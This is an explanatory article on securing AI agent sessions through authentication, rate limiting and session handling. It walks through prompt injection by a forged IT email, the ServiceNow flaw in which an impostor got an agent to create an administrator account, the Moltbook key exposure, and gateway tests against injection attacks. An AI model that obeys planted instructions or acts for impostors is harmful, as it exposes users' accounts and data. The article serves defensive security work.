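# Authentication, rate limiting and quarantine of AI agent sessions

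## What an agent session is and who drives it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which lets it act on other systems, for example by sending an email, changing a record or running code. It uses its permissions on behalf of whoever is directing it, so the organisation that runs the agent, its operator, must decide who may start using it, how much that person may do, and when to cut off their access.

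Agent sessions have three main controls. Authentication checks a caller's identity. Rate limiting caps how much a caller may do in a given time. Quarantine reversibly isolates a session, user or agent after suspicious behaviour and keeps the evidence for review. People who run websites and APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program requests data or action from another) have used these controls for decades, and much, but not all, of what they learned applies to agents.

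A mid-sized company might have a helpdesk agent that staff reach through the company's chat program. The agent can read email, open support tickets and reset accounts, just as a human helpdesk worker can. An attacker would want these powers because anyone who can reset an account can usually take it over.

### The loop and the session

Suppose that Dana, who works in finance, tells the agent that her payroll login has stopped working, that IT emailed her about it this morning, and that she wants it fixed. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), the agent in any such system receives a goal, then reasons over its context (all the text the model has in front of it), selects a tool and its arguments, and observes the result, repeating these steps until it judges the goal met.

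In Dana's case, the model first outputs a tool call, which is a request for one action on another system. Here the action is to search her mailbox for this morning's message from IT. The software around the model runs the search and adds the email's text to the context. The model then calls a tool to look up the payroll account and finds it locked. It makes two more calls, one to reset the account and one to open a ticket recording the work, and then the agent writes Dana a reply. Her one message led to four tool calls in a sequence that nobody scripted. Podala Narasimha stresses that the choice of tools is open-ended, and that whatever a tool returns goes back into the context, where it can influence the next choice.

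A session is a bounded run of requests and tool calls that the operator treats as one unit for identity, counting and isolation. Some network protocols have sessions of their own, but HTTP, the protocol of the web, keeps no memory between requests, so a website keeps a visitor logged in by giving the browser an identifier to send back each time. An agent session may rely on a similar identifier, but the operator decides where the session begins and ends. For the helpdesk, a sensible session would begin with Dana's first message and end when she closes the chat or leaves it idle for half an hour, and all four tool calls would count as hers. Many agents keep notes or summaries from earlier sessions, so the isolation is incomplete, and Podala Narasimha warns that text planted once can influence later sessions this way.

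### Caller and driver

The caller is the person or program that opens the session and presents a credential. Here the caller is Dana, but it could also be a program. The agents that Podala Narasimha studies take tasks from automated alerts as well as from chat and tickets. If the helpdesk agent started work because a monitoring program reported that a mail server was down, the monitoring program would be the caller.

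A driver is anyone whose words steer what the agent does. Dana is both the caller and a driver. Whoever wrote the email she mentioned may also be a driver. If IT wrote it, no harm follows. But an outsider may have written it in IT's name and added a line telling the helpdesk to send the new payroll password to a second address. If the agent complies, a stranger who never logged in has steered it. This is called prompt injection, where an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. A driver without a login is not necessarily hostile. A colleague's old ticket note saying that payroll resets should always include a VPN reset steers the agent just as much.

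Podala Narasimha's threat model separates the two roles. One adversary controls some content the agent will read, such as a log line, a ticket or a web page. Another is an insider with a valid login and few privileges who tries to get more out of the agent than their own authority allows. Authentication helps against the insider because it at least attaches a name to the attempt, but it does very little about planted content. Even if the gateway checks Dana's identity perfectly, the stranger's sentence will still enter her session's context under her name.

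### Inbound and outbound access

Inbound access covers who may use the agent and how much, while outbound access covers what the agent may reach once it is running, such as particular mailboxes, ticket queues and people's accounts. Inbound decisions include whether Dana may open a session, how many messages she may send and when to suspend her.

The design of each side has to account for the other, though. The helpdesk agent serves everybody, so it probably has permission to reset any account in the company, while Dana is entitled to have only her own reset. If the inbound check admits her but her identity isn't passed along, the agent could reset the finance director's account at her request. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has more authority than the person asking and uses that authority on the person's behalf. Podala Narasimha proposes that each tool allow only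 what both the user and the agent may do, which works only if the user's identity is established at the inbound check and sent with the agent's request to the tool.

Whether a call is inbound or outbound also depends on the system. A call from the helpdesk agent to the ticket system is outbound for the agent but inbound for the ticket system, which needs its own check. Such checks are often missing. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, cite a study from the same year of 7,973 live remote servers that offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication. Some may offer only public data, in which case the lack of authentication does little harm. But servers with authentication also had problems. In the same study, researchers tested 119 servers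 that used OAuth, the web's standard for granting limited access, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### One request through a gateway

A gateway is a server that stands between callers, agents and tools, and that can check, count and refuse each request. When Dana sends her message, it arrives at the gateway before it reaches the agent. The usual order of events is this:

1. The gateway identifies the caller. It looks for a credential and verifies it. If the credential is missing or invalid, the gateway refuses with the code 401. (The official name of 401 is "Unauthorized", which is unfortunate, since the problem is one of authentication.)
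2. It checks permission. Dana may use the helpdesk agent; a contractor perhaps may not. Code 403 means that the server understood the request and will not allow it.
3. It checks the limit. If the company allows thirty messages an hour and this is Dana's thirty-first, she gets code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with a time after which to try again.
4. It passes the request to the agent, ideally with Dana's identity attached, and adds one to her count.

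The credential is commonly an API key or an access token. An API key is a long-lived secret string that identifies the program sending it. An access token is usually short-lived. A login service issues it after Dana signs in, and the chat program then sends it with each request. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community under a nonprofit foundation, and its risk lists serve as a baseline for much of the software industry. In *Broken Authentication*, it advises using API keys only to authenticate client programs, never users.

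For example, the developer Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* describes a hobby project, an agent with twelve tools for querying its owner's health data. The agent sends a key to a gateway with every tool call, so every call is authenticated. However, the key identifies only the application, not the person using it. This doesn't matter with a single user, but if the helpdesk agent worked the same way for two thousand staff, the ticket system would treat them all as one caller.

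Identity comes first in the sequence because the later steps depend on it. Tyk, which sells gateways, notes in *OWASP API security* that a gateway that can't identify the client is less able to authorize its requests. A limit of thirty messages per person also requires knowing who sent each message. Login is an exception because the caller isn't identified yet, so the gateway has to count attempts by something else, such as the network address or the account under attack. OWASP recommends stricter limits on login than the ordinary ones, and the same protection for password recovery. A helpdesk agent that resets accounts is in effect a password-recovery page that takes requests in prose, so an operator who gives it the limits of an ordinary chat program has under-protected it.

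### What conventional API security assumes

A conventional API offers a fixed set of operations. On a payroll system, one address returns a payslip and another changes a bank account number. A developer wrote the code that calls them, and a reviewer could read the order of the calls beforehand. Permission to call an address is permission to do one known thing. Wei and Xiong trace this assumption through sixty years of access-control design, from the permission tables of 1960s operating systems to OAuth, and argue that agents break it because the model's output now determines which requests are made.

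The helpdesk agent has a single inbound operation, sending a message, and permission to send one covers everything from asking about printer paper to resetting an account. The tools behind the agent can still be a fixed set. Velida's twelve are set when the program compiles, and adding another takes a code change. But nobody knows in advance which tools the agent will call, in what order or with what arguments. Wei and Xiong give the example of two plans for the same report, one that drafts it locally from approved records and one that sends those records to an outside analysis service. Either would satisfy the user, but the second discloses data unnecessarily.

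Operators of conventional APIs can also estimate how much work a call will take. Fetching a payslip takes about as much work today as it did yesterday, so a cap on calls per minute also limits load. This limit is approximate, because resource use rarely grows in step with the number of requests. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, notes that different inputs send the program down different paths. Some APIs also accept many operations in one request, but the server can count them before it runs any. With an agent, the operator doesn't know how many tool calls a message will trigger until the agent has made them. Dana's message led to four, and a message of the same length asking the agent to close every duplicate ticket in the queue might lead to four hundred. An agent can also repeat a tool call over and over, which OWASP calls "loop amplification", as *OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier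 and colleagues, reports. Even a single call can request too much data. Velida imagines an attacker who gets the agent to request a hundred years of health records at once, and guards against it with a 365-day maximum in the tool's own code, which the model cannot override.

A conventional gateway also treats the caller as the author of the request. If Dana's credential arrives with an instruction to change a bank account number, then Dana, or software she chose to run, wrote that instruction, and the company can hold her to it. Cross-site request forgery is a long-standing exception on the web. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request that the visitor never wrote, with the visitor's login attached. Developers dealt with this largely by having the genuine page include a secret value that other pages can't read. No such marker reliably separates Dana's text from the email's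 text once both are in the model's context. As Podala Narasimha writes, an agent "does not reliably distinguish instructions from data."

Wei and Xiong conclude that prompt injection is an access control problem rather than a model robustness problem, because it attacks the information that authorization relies on. Podala Narasimha reaches a similar conclusion by requiring every control to hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent. Under that assumption, a gateway can still establish that Dana opened the session as reliably as before, but it can no longer infer that Dana is behind each action the session takes.

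### Identity and resource use in the two OWASP lists

OWASP listed the ten main API risks in 2019 and revised the list in 2023, according to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with more than 100 contributors. Both lists cover identity risks, the first for APIs and the second for agentic applications.

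Broken Authentication ranks second in the API list, and its advice covers weak passwords, repeated guessing and API keys used in the wrong role. No entry in the agentic list is devoted to how a person logs in. The closest is the third, Identity and Privilege Abuse, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes as exploiting delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by one of the list's leaders, gives an example in which a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. The token leaks to a lesser agent during a handoff, and an attacker who can send requests to that agent uses the token to make a private repository public. Inherited credentials also make it harder to tell who did what, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls an attribution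 gap that attackers can exploit.

The agentic list covers the driver without a login in its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack. The API list has only a loosely related entry, its tenth, about developers who trust data from other companies' APIs too readily.

The API list covers resource use in much more detail. Under its fourth entry, *Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, an API is vulnerable if any of eight limits is missing or badly set, including limits on execution time, memory, operations per request and spending with outside providers. OWASP's release notes for 2023, quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, describe a deliberate shift in emphasis from the pace of consumption to the resources consumed. That shift suits agents rather well, because one slow request can set off a lot of work.

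Unbounded Consumption is tenth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications, but OWASP's agentic list has no equivalent entry. The agentic material mostly presents limits as remedies for other problems. Sotiropoulos recommends throttles and rate limits to contain the damage when an agent misbehaves. OWASP's advice on Tool Misuse, as Velida quotes it, includes a maximum rate for each tool and caps on cost, rate or tokens (the units of text by which providers usually bill model use), with automatic throttling or revocation above those caps. Velida went through that advice point by point and still had no count of tool calls per session. The gap is tolerable for a private project, but Velida warns that where many users share one agent, a prompt injection in one user's session could use up part of everyone else's quota.

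## Authentication: proving who is calling, and keeping the session tied to them

When Dana asks the helpdesk agent to fix her payroll login, she types the message, the company's chat program sends it, and the agent makes calls to the mailbox, the ticket system and payroll. The caller could therefore be Dana, the chat program or the agent, and when a gateway authenticates one of them, that doesn't verify the other two.

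### Application, user and agent

Checking the connecting application shows that a request came from the company's chat program and not from a script on a stranger's laptop. It doesn't show who typed the message. Checking the human user shows that it was Dana. Checking the agent lets the payroll system distinguish a reset Dana made by hand from one the helpdesk agent made for her. That matters to anyone investigating a bad reset or trying to switch the agent off without locking Dana out.

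With older software, one identity check was often enough. A nightly payroll export, for example, has one fixed job and doesn't act on behalf of a user. But the helpdesk agent works for Dana at 10:00 and for the finance director at 10:05, so knowing the agent's identity isn't enough to decide what it may do next.

Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has recommended that client programs identify themselves by name in every request. The sender can enter any name, so the field is useful for logging but not for deciding whom to admit.

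Official guidance on agent identity is recent and still rather thin. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to specific users so that somebody stays accountable, and log an agent's actions under its own identity. Their candidate standards, most of which companies already use, include OAuth for permissions, OpenID Connect for logins, SPIFFE for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems.

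The draft puts the harder questions to the public: what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and whether its identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed identity makes the helpdesk agent easy to list and disable, while a fresh one for each task limits what a stolen credential can reach. Booth and colleagues also limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, and set aside external agents from untrusted sources. That scope includes Dana's helpdesk but not a public service desk that other people's agents may contact.

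NIST has continued the work in a series of posts. Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agentic AI needs a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out principles for such systems.

### Four kinds of credential, and what a thief gets

A shared secret, most familiarly an API key, is a string that both sides know. The program sends the string itself with each request, and the gateway compares it with its own record. Anyone who sees the string in a request, a log or a configuration file can copy it and have the same access as the application until the secret is changed. If the application can also state which user it is acting for, and nothing else checks that claim, the thief can impersonate any of the two thousand staff.

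A user access token is tied to one person, but anyone who presents Dana's token gets her access without further proof. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* warns that requests made with a stolen access token look legitimate to the server. The protocol has two main remedies: login services should keep access tokens short-lived, and servers must reject any token that the login service did not issue specifically for them, so the payroll server would reject a token stolen from the ticket system.

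Short token lifetimes help less with agents than with people. An access token that lasts an hour, stolen at a random moment, has thirty minutes left on average. In that time, a person using a payroll screen might take a few dozen actions, while a program making one tool call every two seconds would make 900 calls. Clients often also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens, and a thief who steals it can keep access after the original access token expires. The protocol therefore requires login services to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that cannot keep a secret, such as programs on users' own machines.

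The breadth of an access token matters as much as its lifetime. The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol (2025) describes a server that advertises every permission it has and a client that requests them all, so that one access token covers files, databases and administration. A thief can use that token for purposes unrelated to the original task, and cancelling it stops every workflow that relied on it. The guidance recommends starting with low-risk read access and requesting more when the user first attempts something privileged. Dana's access token might at first cover only her own tickets.

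NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on 15 September for protecting access tokens in general from exposure and misuse. The guidelines advise agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). Booth and colleagues had already listed NIST's work on token security among the documents to apply to agents.

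A delegated access token is the usual solution to the confused deputy problem. The agent sends the access token from Dana's login to the login service and receives a new one that names both Dana and the helpdesk agent acting for her. OAuth's token exchange extension supports this. The payroll system can now allow only actions that both Dana and the agent are permitted to take, and its log shows that the agent acted at Dana's request. Someone who steals the new token gets a small part of Dana's authority, perhaps the power to reset her own payroll account for the next ten minutes.

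The Model Context Protocol forbids servers that offer tools from passing Dana's original access token on to another service. A server that needs another company's API must obtain a separate access token for it. If the server forwarded the original token, the downstream log could attribute requests to the wrong source, and clients could get around rate limits and monitoring that depend on knowing which service a token was meant for.

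With a per-message signature, the sender combines each message with a secret key to produce a short code, then sends the message and the code but never the key. Someone who copies a signed message has only that message, and can't alter it or sign another. If they steal the key, they can sign anything in Dana's name until somebody replaces it.

### One secret for every customer: CVE-2025-12420

A 2025 flaw in ServiceNow (CVE-2025-12420), which many large companies use to run their helpdesks, involved both the application's credential and the user's. AppOmni, the security company that found it, explains that ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Each connection has its own secret, which authenticates the outside program. A separate step, called auto-linking, matches the person using that program to a ServiceNow account.

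When ServiceNow extended the chatbot to AI agents, it added new connections for them and made two design errors. First, it gave every customer the same secret, which never changed, so anyone who learned it could use it against any customer that had the feature switched on. Second, the auto-linking step required only an email address, with no password or second factor, so a stranger with the shared secret could impersonate any employee by entering that employee's address. This route also bypassed the companies' own single sign-on.

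An email address identifies an account, but giving one is not evidence that the account is yours. Most companies also build staff addresses from a pattern that outsiders can guess.

AppOmni judged that these two errors alone carried relatively little risk. Virtual Agent follows workflows that developers wrote in advance, such as filing a ticket, so an impostor could run only those workflows. Its replies went to a preset address that the impostor didn't control. The worst use AppOmni found was to send a human support worker a message in an administrator's name, in the hope that the worker would act on it.

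The agents changed that, because the chatbot's interface could reach an internal ServiceNow workflow for running them. The workflow would run any active agent that the user had permission to run, including agents that no administrator had deployed to a chat channel. One example agent, which ServiceNow had shipped to all customers of the product, could create records in any database table, including those that store user accounts and administrator rights. AppOmni's researcher, who started without an account, got this agent to create one and make it an administrator, and then logged in.

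An impostor who can't see the replies will struggle to steer an ordinary chatbot through several steps, because each step may depend on the result of the one before. Missing replies give much less protection when the target is an agent, because it carries those results forward itself. The agent in AppOmni's test asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the user in the conversation, who was the impostor. Confirmation protects against an impostor only if the answer must come through a channel the impostor doesn't control, such as a prompt on the real administrator's phone.

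AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow had changed the secrets and removed the example agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and says ServiceNow sent an update to most of the customers whose systems it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the patched versions. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, followed on 12 January. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a copy of that record with an added assessment, lists no known exploitation and classes the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's excessive power better than the missing login.

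AppOmni calls the changes point-in-time fixes, because customers can still build equally powerful agents or equally weak account links themselves. It recommends requiring a second factor whenever an outside user links to an account, which would have stopped this attack at the impersonation step. The linking script must also carry out the check, so changing the setting alone isn't enough. AppOmni also advises companies to review each agent before deploying it and to disable active agents that nobody has used for 90 days, because attackers could use this flaw to run agents that nobody had deployed. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, but following this advice doesn't require buying it.

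### Moltbook: the key is the agent

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, gave each agent an API key and treated whoever sent that key as the agent. This ordinary design is sound only while the keys stay secret. Within minutes of browsing the site, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that the keys were exposed. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. This is normal with the database service Moltbook used, provided the developer also sets rules about which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had set no such rules, so anyone could read and write the whole database, including about 1.5 million agents' API keys.

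With one of those keys, a stranger could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to, and the platform had no other way to detect the impersonation. The damage also extended beyond Moltbook, because the database held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts in plain text.

Moltbook identified agents only by their possession of a key. It could not tell an AI agent from a person running a script. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind the platform's 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Verifying the owners' identities, for example with government ID, would have required another, separate check.

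Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook had closed the last hole by 01:00, after four rounds of fixes. The first rounds stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables but still let them change posts, which Wiz demonstrated by editing one. On a site whose readers are agents, an edited post can carry a prompt injection to all of them. A key that someone copied before the database was closed still works until it is revoked.

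A service can store a hash of each API key instead of the key itself. A hash is a value that is easy to compute from the key but can't feasibly be turned back into it. When a request arrives, the service hashes the key it received and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the stored hashes can't use them to log in.

### Signing every message: aiAuthZ

Both incidents involved credentials that kept working for anyone who had a copy. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that requires fresh proof with each message from the user. The components are standard cryptography, as Kodathala admits, and the contribution is how they are combined.

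Each user receives a secret key at enrolment, through a separate channel, and has one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. Suppose that Dana is a member and the head of IT is an owner. Before Dana's message leaves her machine, the software there computes

signature = HMAC-SHA256(Dana's key; user ID, session ID, hash of the message, one-time number, time)

HMAC-SHA256 is a function that mixes a secret key with some data and returns a 256-bit code. Any change to the key or the data produces a completely different code, and nobody without the key can work out the right one. The one-time number is random and serves for a single message. On receiving the message, the gateway does the following:

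1. It checks the time. By default, the timestamp must fall within a window of 300 seconds.
2. It recomputes the signature with its own copy of Dana's key and compares the two. If anyone has changed a word of the message, or put another user's ID on it, they differ.
3. It looks up the one-time number in a store of numbers already used. If the number is there, someone is replaying an old message, and the gateway refuses. If not, the gateway adds it.
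4. It checks the session. The first verified message ties the session to Dana, and the gateway rejects anyone else's message in that session, even a correctly signed one.
5. It records the message as the session's active message, for a limited time. Every tool call from the agent must quote the active message's identifier.

The one-time number stops a copied message from working again before the time window closes, and because of the window, the gateway doesn't have to store every number forever.

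When the agent then asks to reset an account, the gateway looks up whose message is active and applies that person's permissions. It checks the role first, then the arguments (which files, web addresses or recipients the call names), then the rate limits. If the email in Dana's mailbox contains "the head of IT has approved this", the permissions stay the same, because authority comes from the signature and the head of IT hasn't signed anything.

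The keys, the rules and the store of used numbers are on a separate host that the agent has no credentials for. If they were on the agent's machine, an attacker who steered the agent might get it to read Dana's key or rewrite its own permissions. The gateway can also hold the passwords for other systems. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway fills them in only after it has approved the call.

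All of this fails if the agent can act without going through the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still on, and the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The operator has to switch off the duplicate tools or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.

For the evaluation, Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. Fifteen models faced each attack five times, and a dangerous tool call in any of the five runs counted as an attempt. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and more expensive models did not reliably refuse more. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls succeeded.

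The test's design guaranteed that zero. The caller was always a non-owner and the dangerous tools were reserved for owners, so the rules had to block any call to those tools. Kodathala acknowledges this, and claims only that the outcome is the same whichever model the operator runs.

A second comparison, which removes parts of the design and covers nine cases from the same study, gives more evidence about identity. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version with rules about arguments but no check on the user blocked four, and a version with delegation credentials but no rules about arguments blocked none. In the five cases that the argument rules missed, an outsider poses as the owner and asks for something the owner legitimately does, such as running a shell command. Rules that can't distinguish the two people must allow both or refuse both. This is good evidence for checking the user,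 though nine cases is few and Kodathala rebuilt the rival designs' logic instead of running the actual systems. The delegation test was also harsh, since such designs normally work alongside a separate set of rules.

In a third test, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker by using a list of known payees. Checking identity did not help, because the planted instructions had arrived in the real user's own session and the signature was genuine. The false IT email in Dana's mailbox is the same kind of attack. The payee list also stopped a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

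A decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a call to the model, so the delay is negligible. A more serious drawback is that the gateway must keep a usable copy of every user's key to recompute signatures. It can encrypt these keys, as aiAuthZ does, but it can't replace them with hashes as Moltbook could have done. The gateway could also forge Dana's signature, so a court might not accept the records even if her employer does. Public-key signatures would solve both problems because the gateway would store only public keys, which can verify signatures but not create them. Kodathala chose shared-key signatures because they are faster and simpler to manage.

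### Session hijacking

If a website checks Dana's password once and afterwards accepts her session identifier alone, the identifier becomes a credential. Session hijacking exploits this. The 2025 Model Context Protocol defines it as an attack in which someone obtains the session identifier that a server gave to a client and uses it to impersonate that client.

The protocol's guidance describes two ways an impostor can use Dana's session identifier. In the simpler one, the impostor sends requests and the server carries them out as Dana's. In the other, several servers share a queue of events sorted by session identifier. The impostor adds an event under Dana's identifier, and another server delivers it to her client as though it belonged to her session. Her client may then act on it, so the impostor can steer her agent with one planted instruction, without posing as Dana for long.

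The 2025 version therefore states that servers "MUST NOT use sessions for authentication". A server that implements authorization must verify every inbound request, whatever session identifier it carries, because the access token shows who sent the request and the identifier shows only which conversation it belongs to. The guidance also recommends storing session data under both the user's ID and the session identifier, with the user ID taken from the verified access token and never from anything the client wrote. If a contractor gets hold of Dana's session identifier, the server then looks it up with the contractor's user ID and finds no session data.

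Not all software followed this. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the protocol's official Python toolkit routed requests by session identifier alone and did not check that the sender was the person who had opened the session. Even if every request carried a valid login, the contractor could get into Dana's session by sending her session identifier with his own login.

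### Why the protocol dropped its sessions

On 28 July 2026 the Model Context Protocol removed sessions and the opening handshake in which client and server agreed on a version and features. Each request now carries that information.

Alexander's main argument for the change was that after more than a year nobody could say what a session was, not that sessions were insecure. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost none of them resumed an old session after a restart. The developer of a tool server could not know whether a session meant one action, one conversation or a whole working day.

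Sessions also forced all saved state to have the same scope. Alexander imagines an agent that sends out several helper agents to shop for one order. The helpers should share a basket, but each needs its own browser. They would interfere with each other's browsers if they shared a session, and fill separate baskets if they didn't. Because a server might offer different tools in different sessions, every helper also had to fetch every server's list of tools again. Ten helpers using twenty servers would make 200 requests before starting work, compared with 20 if they could share one copy of each list.

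Operators had a separate reason to want the change, because any request can now go to any copy of a server without the copies sharing storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Relatively few servers lost anything by it. Alexander used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers and found that 90% did not use the session identifier in their own code. About 2.5% kept application data under it, and 0.5% had tied parts of their login process to it.

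A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle. For example, a tool that creates a basket returns a basket number, which the model passes back as an argument whenever it adds an item. The model can hold several handles and choose which ones to share with a helper.

Handles end up in places where session identifiers rarely did, such as chat logs, prompts for helper agents and text that people copy and paste. The Model Context Protocol's current guidance therefore applies the authentication rule to handles. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and should store each handle under the verified user's ID and refuse it from anyone else. Alexander compares a handle to the address of a Google document. Anyone may see the address, but the document opens only for people on the access list.

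A server without any login can't check who a handle belongs to, so anyone who has the handle can use it. For these servers, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. At a billion guesses a second, finding a particular 128-bit handle would take around 5 × 10²¹ years on average. The realistic danger is a leak, and the limited lifetime restricts how long a leaked handle can be used.

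### Tying requests together without a protocol session

Removing sessions did not remove any authentication that servers should have relied on. Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that clients already sent API keys or OAuth access tokens with every request. Some operators did lose a convenient label for grouping requests. Alexander notes that some servers had sorted their logs and rate limits by session identifier, but that this had never worked well. If a client opened a new session for each tool call, every call started with a fresh allowance, so a limit of thirty calls per session had no effect.

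Alexander would instead use the authenticated principal, meaning the user or program that the credential identifies, or an identifier attached to the individual request. A rate limit on Dana should count by the user ID in her verified access token, because reopening the chat window doesn't give her a new user ID. Quarantine often needs a narrower identifier. If the agent has read a poisoned email in one of her conversations, the operator would like to freeze that conversation and let her carry on with the rest of her work, but her user ID covers all her conversations. An identifier for a single request is too narrow, because the next tool call will have a different one.

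The operator therefore has to define the session. In the helpdesk's case, the gateway would create a random session identifier when Dana's first message arrives and store it with her user ID. It would then attach the identifier to each later tool call and close the session after half an hour without activity. The gateway must also check on every request that the identifier belongs to the person presenting it, or it will recreate the problem that the protocol just removed. aiAuthZ takes a similar approach, tying each session to its first verified user.

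The gateway has to supply the identifier used for rate limits and quarantine. The new version of the protocol also documents how to attach tracing information, which helps engineers investigate an incident by following one piece of work across several systems. But if the client supplies the trace number, a misbehaving client can escape any limit or quarantine tied to it by sending a new number with each request.

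Two other changes affect what the gateway can count. Clients must now name the operation and the tool in the headers of HTTP requests, and the release announcement mentions rate limiters among the programs that can use this. A gateway can therefore allow Dana fifty mailbox searches and three account resets without reading the body of each request. But a tool call that needs something from the user partway through, such as a confirmation, now takes two requests, because the server replies that it needs an answer and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. A gateway that counts requests will count a reset that needs confirmation twice.

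Older software will be around for a while. Vaswani explains that the new server toolkit can answer clients that use the 2025 version but doesn't keep sessions for them, so an operator who still needs those sessions has to run the old server alongside the new one. Meanwhile, the same agent may reach some tools with a protocol session and others without one, which is another reason to count by an identifier that the gateway controls.

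Counting requests by principal also depends on which principal the credential identifies. If the helpdesk agent calls the ticket system with a single credential of its own, one person exceeding the limit there would block all two thousand staff, and a quarantine would also block everyone. If the agent uses a delegated access token that names both Dana and the agent, the ticket system can slow or block only her requests.

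## People who steer an agent without logging in

A delegated access token can show the payroll system that the helpdesk agent is acting for Dana. It can't show whose words led the agent to request the reset. The argument that this matters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To control who can drive an agent, an operator must account for everyone whose words steer it.
2. Agents take direction from content they read, as well as from the caller's messages.
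3. The people who write that content present no credential.
4. So authenticating the caller does not settle who drives the agent.

Evidence supports the second premise. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to steer 13 leading models through planted content. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, but the argument holds as long as some attempts work. Harmless steering is also routine. Dana mentioned IT's email because she wanted the agent to act on it, so an operator can't simply forbid agents to take direction from what they read.

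The third premise has exceptions. Whoever emailed Dana from IT logged in to the company's mail system, and mail servers can often verify which organisation a message came from. But the agent usually receives only the text, not the result of that check.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. A human clerk reads letters from strangers, and nobody asks the letter writers to log in. The employer trusts the clerk's judgment and limits what the clerk may do. An agent's judgment is less dependable when reading strangers' text, so the limits matter more. Wei and Xiong show formally, under stated assumptions, that "data cannot widen authority". If the operator fixes what a task may do before the agent reads anything, and enforces this outside the model, no document can expand those permissions.

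An operator who manages that can account for unknown authors without identifying them. The remaining risk is harm that the task's permissions allow. Dana is allowed to reset her own payroll password, and if her permission doesn't specify where the new password goes, the agent can follow the false IT email and send it elsewhere without exceeding her authority.

### The confused deputy, old and new

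Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

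Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a particular file. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler holds another for the statistics. A user without a capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

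*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem precisely for agents. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for an authenticated user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

Dana's request that the agent reset the finance director's account fits this definition, and a payroll system that checks both her permissions and the agent's will refuse it. The false IT email doesn't fit, because Dana is the authenticated user and both she and the agent are allowed to reset her account. The stranger lacks permission, but nobody checks for it because the stranger isn't a party to the session. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this newer kind of confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

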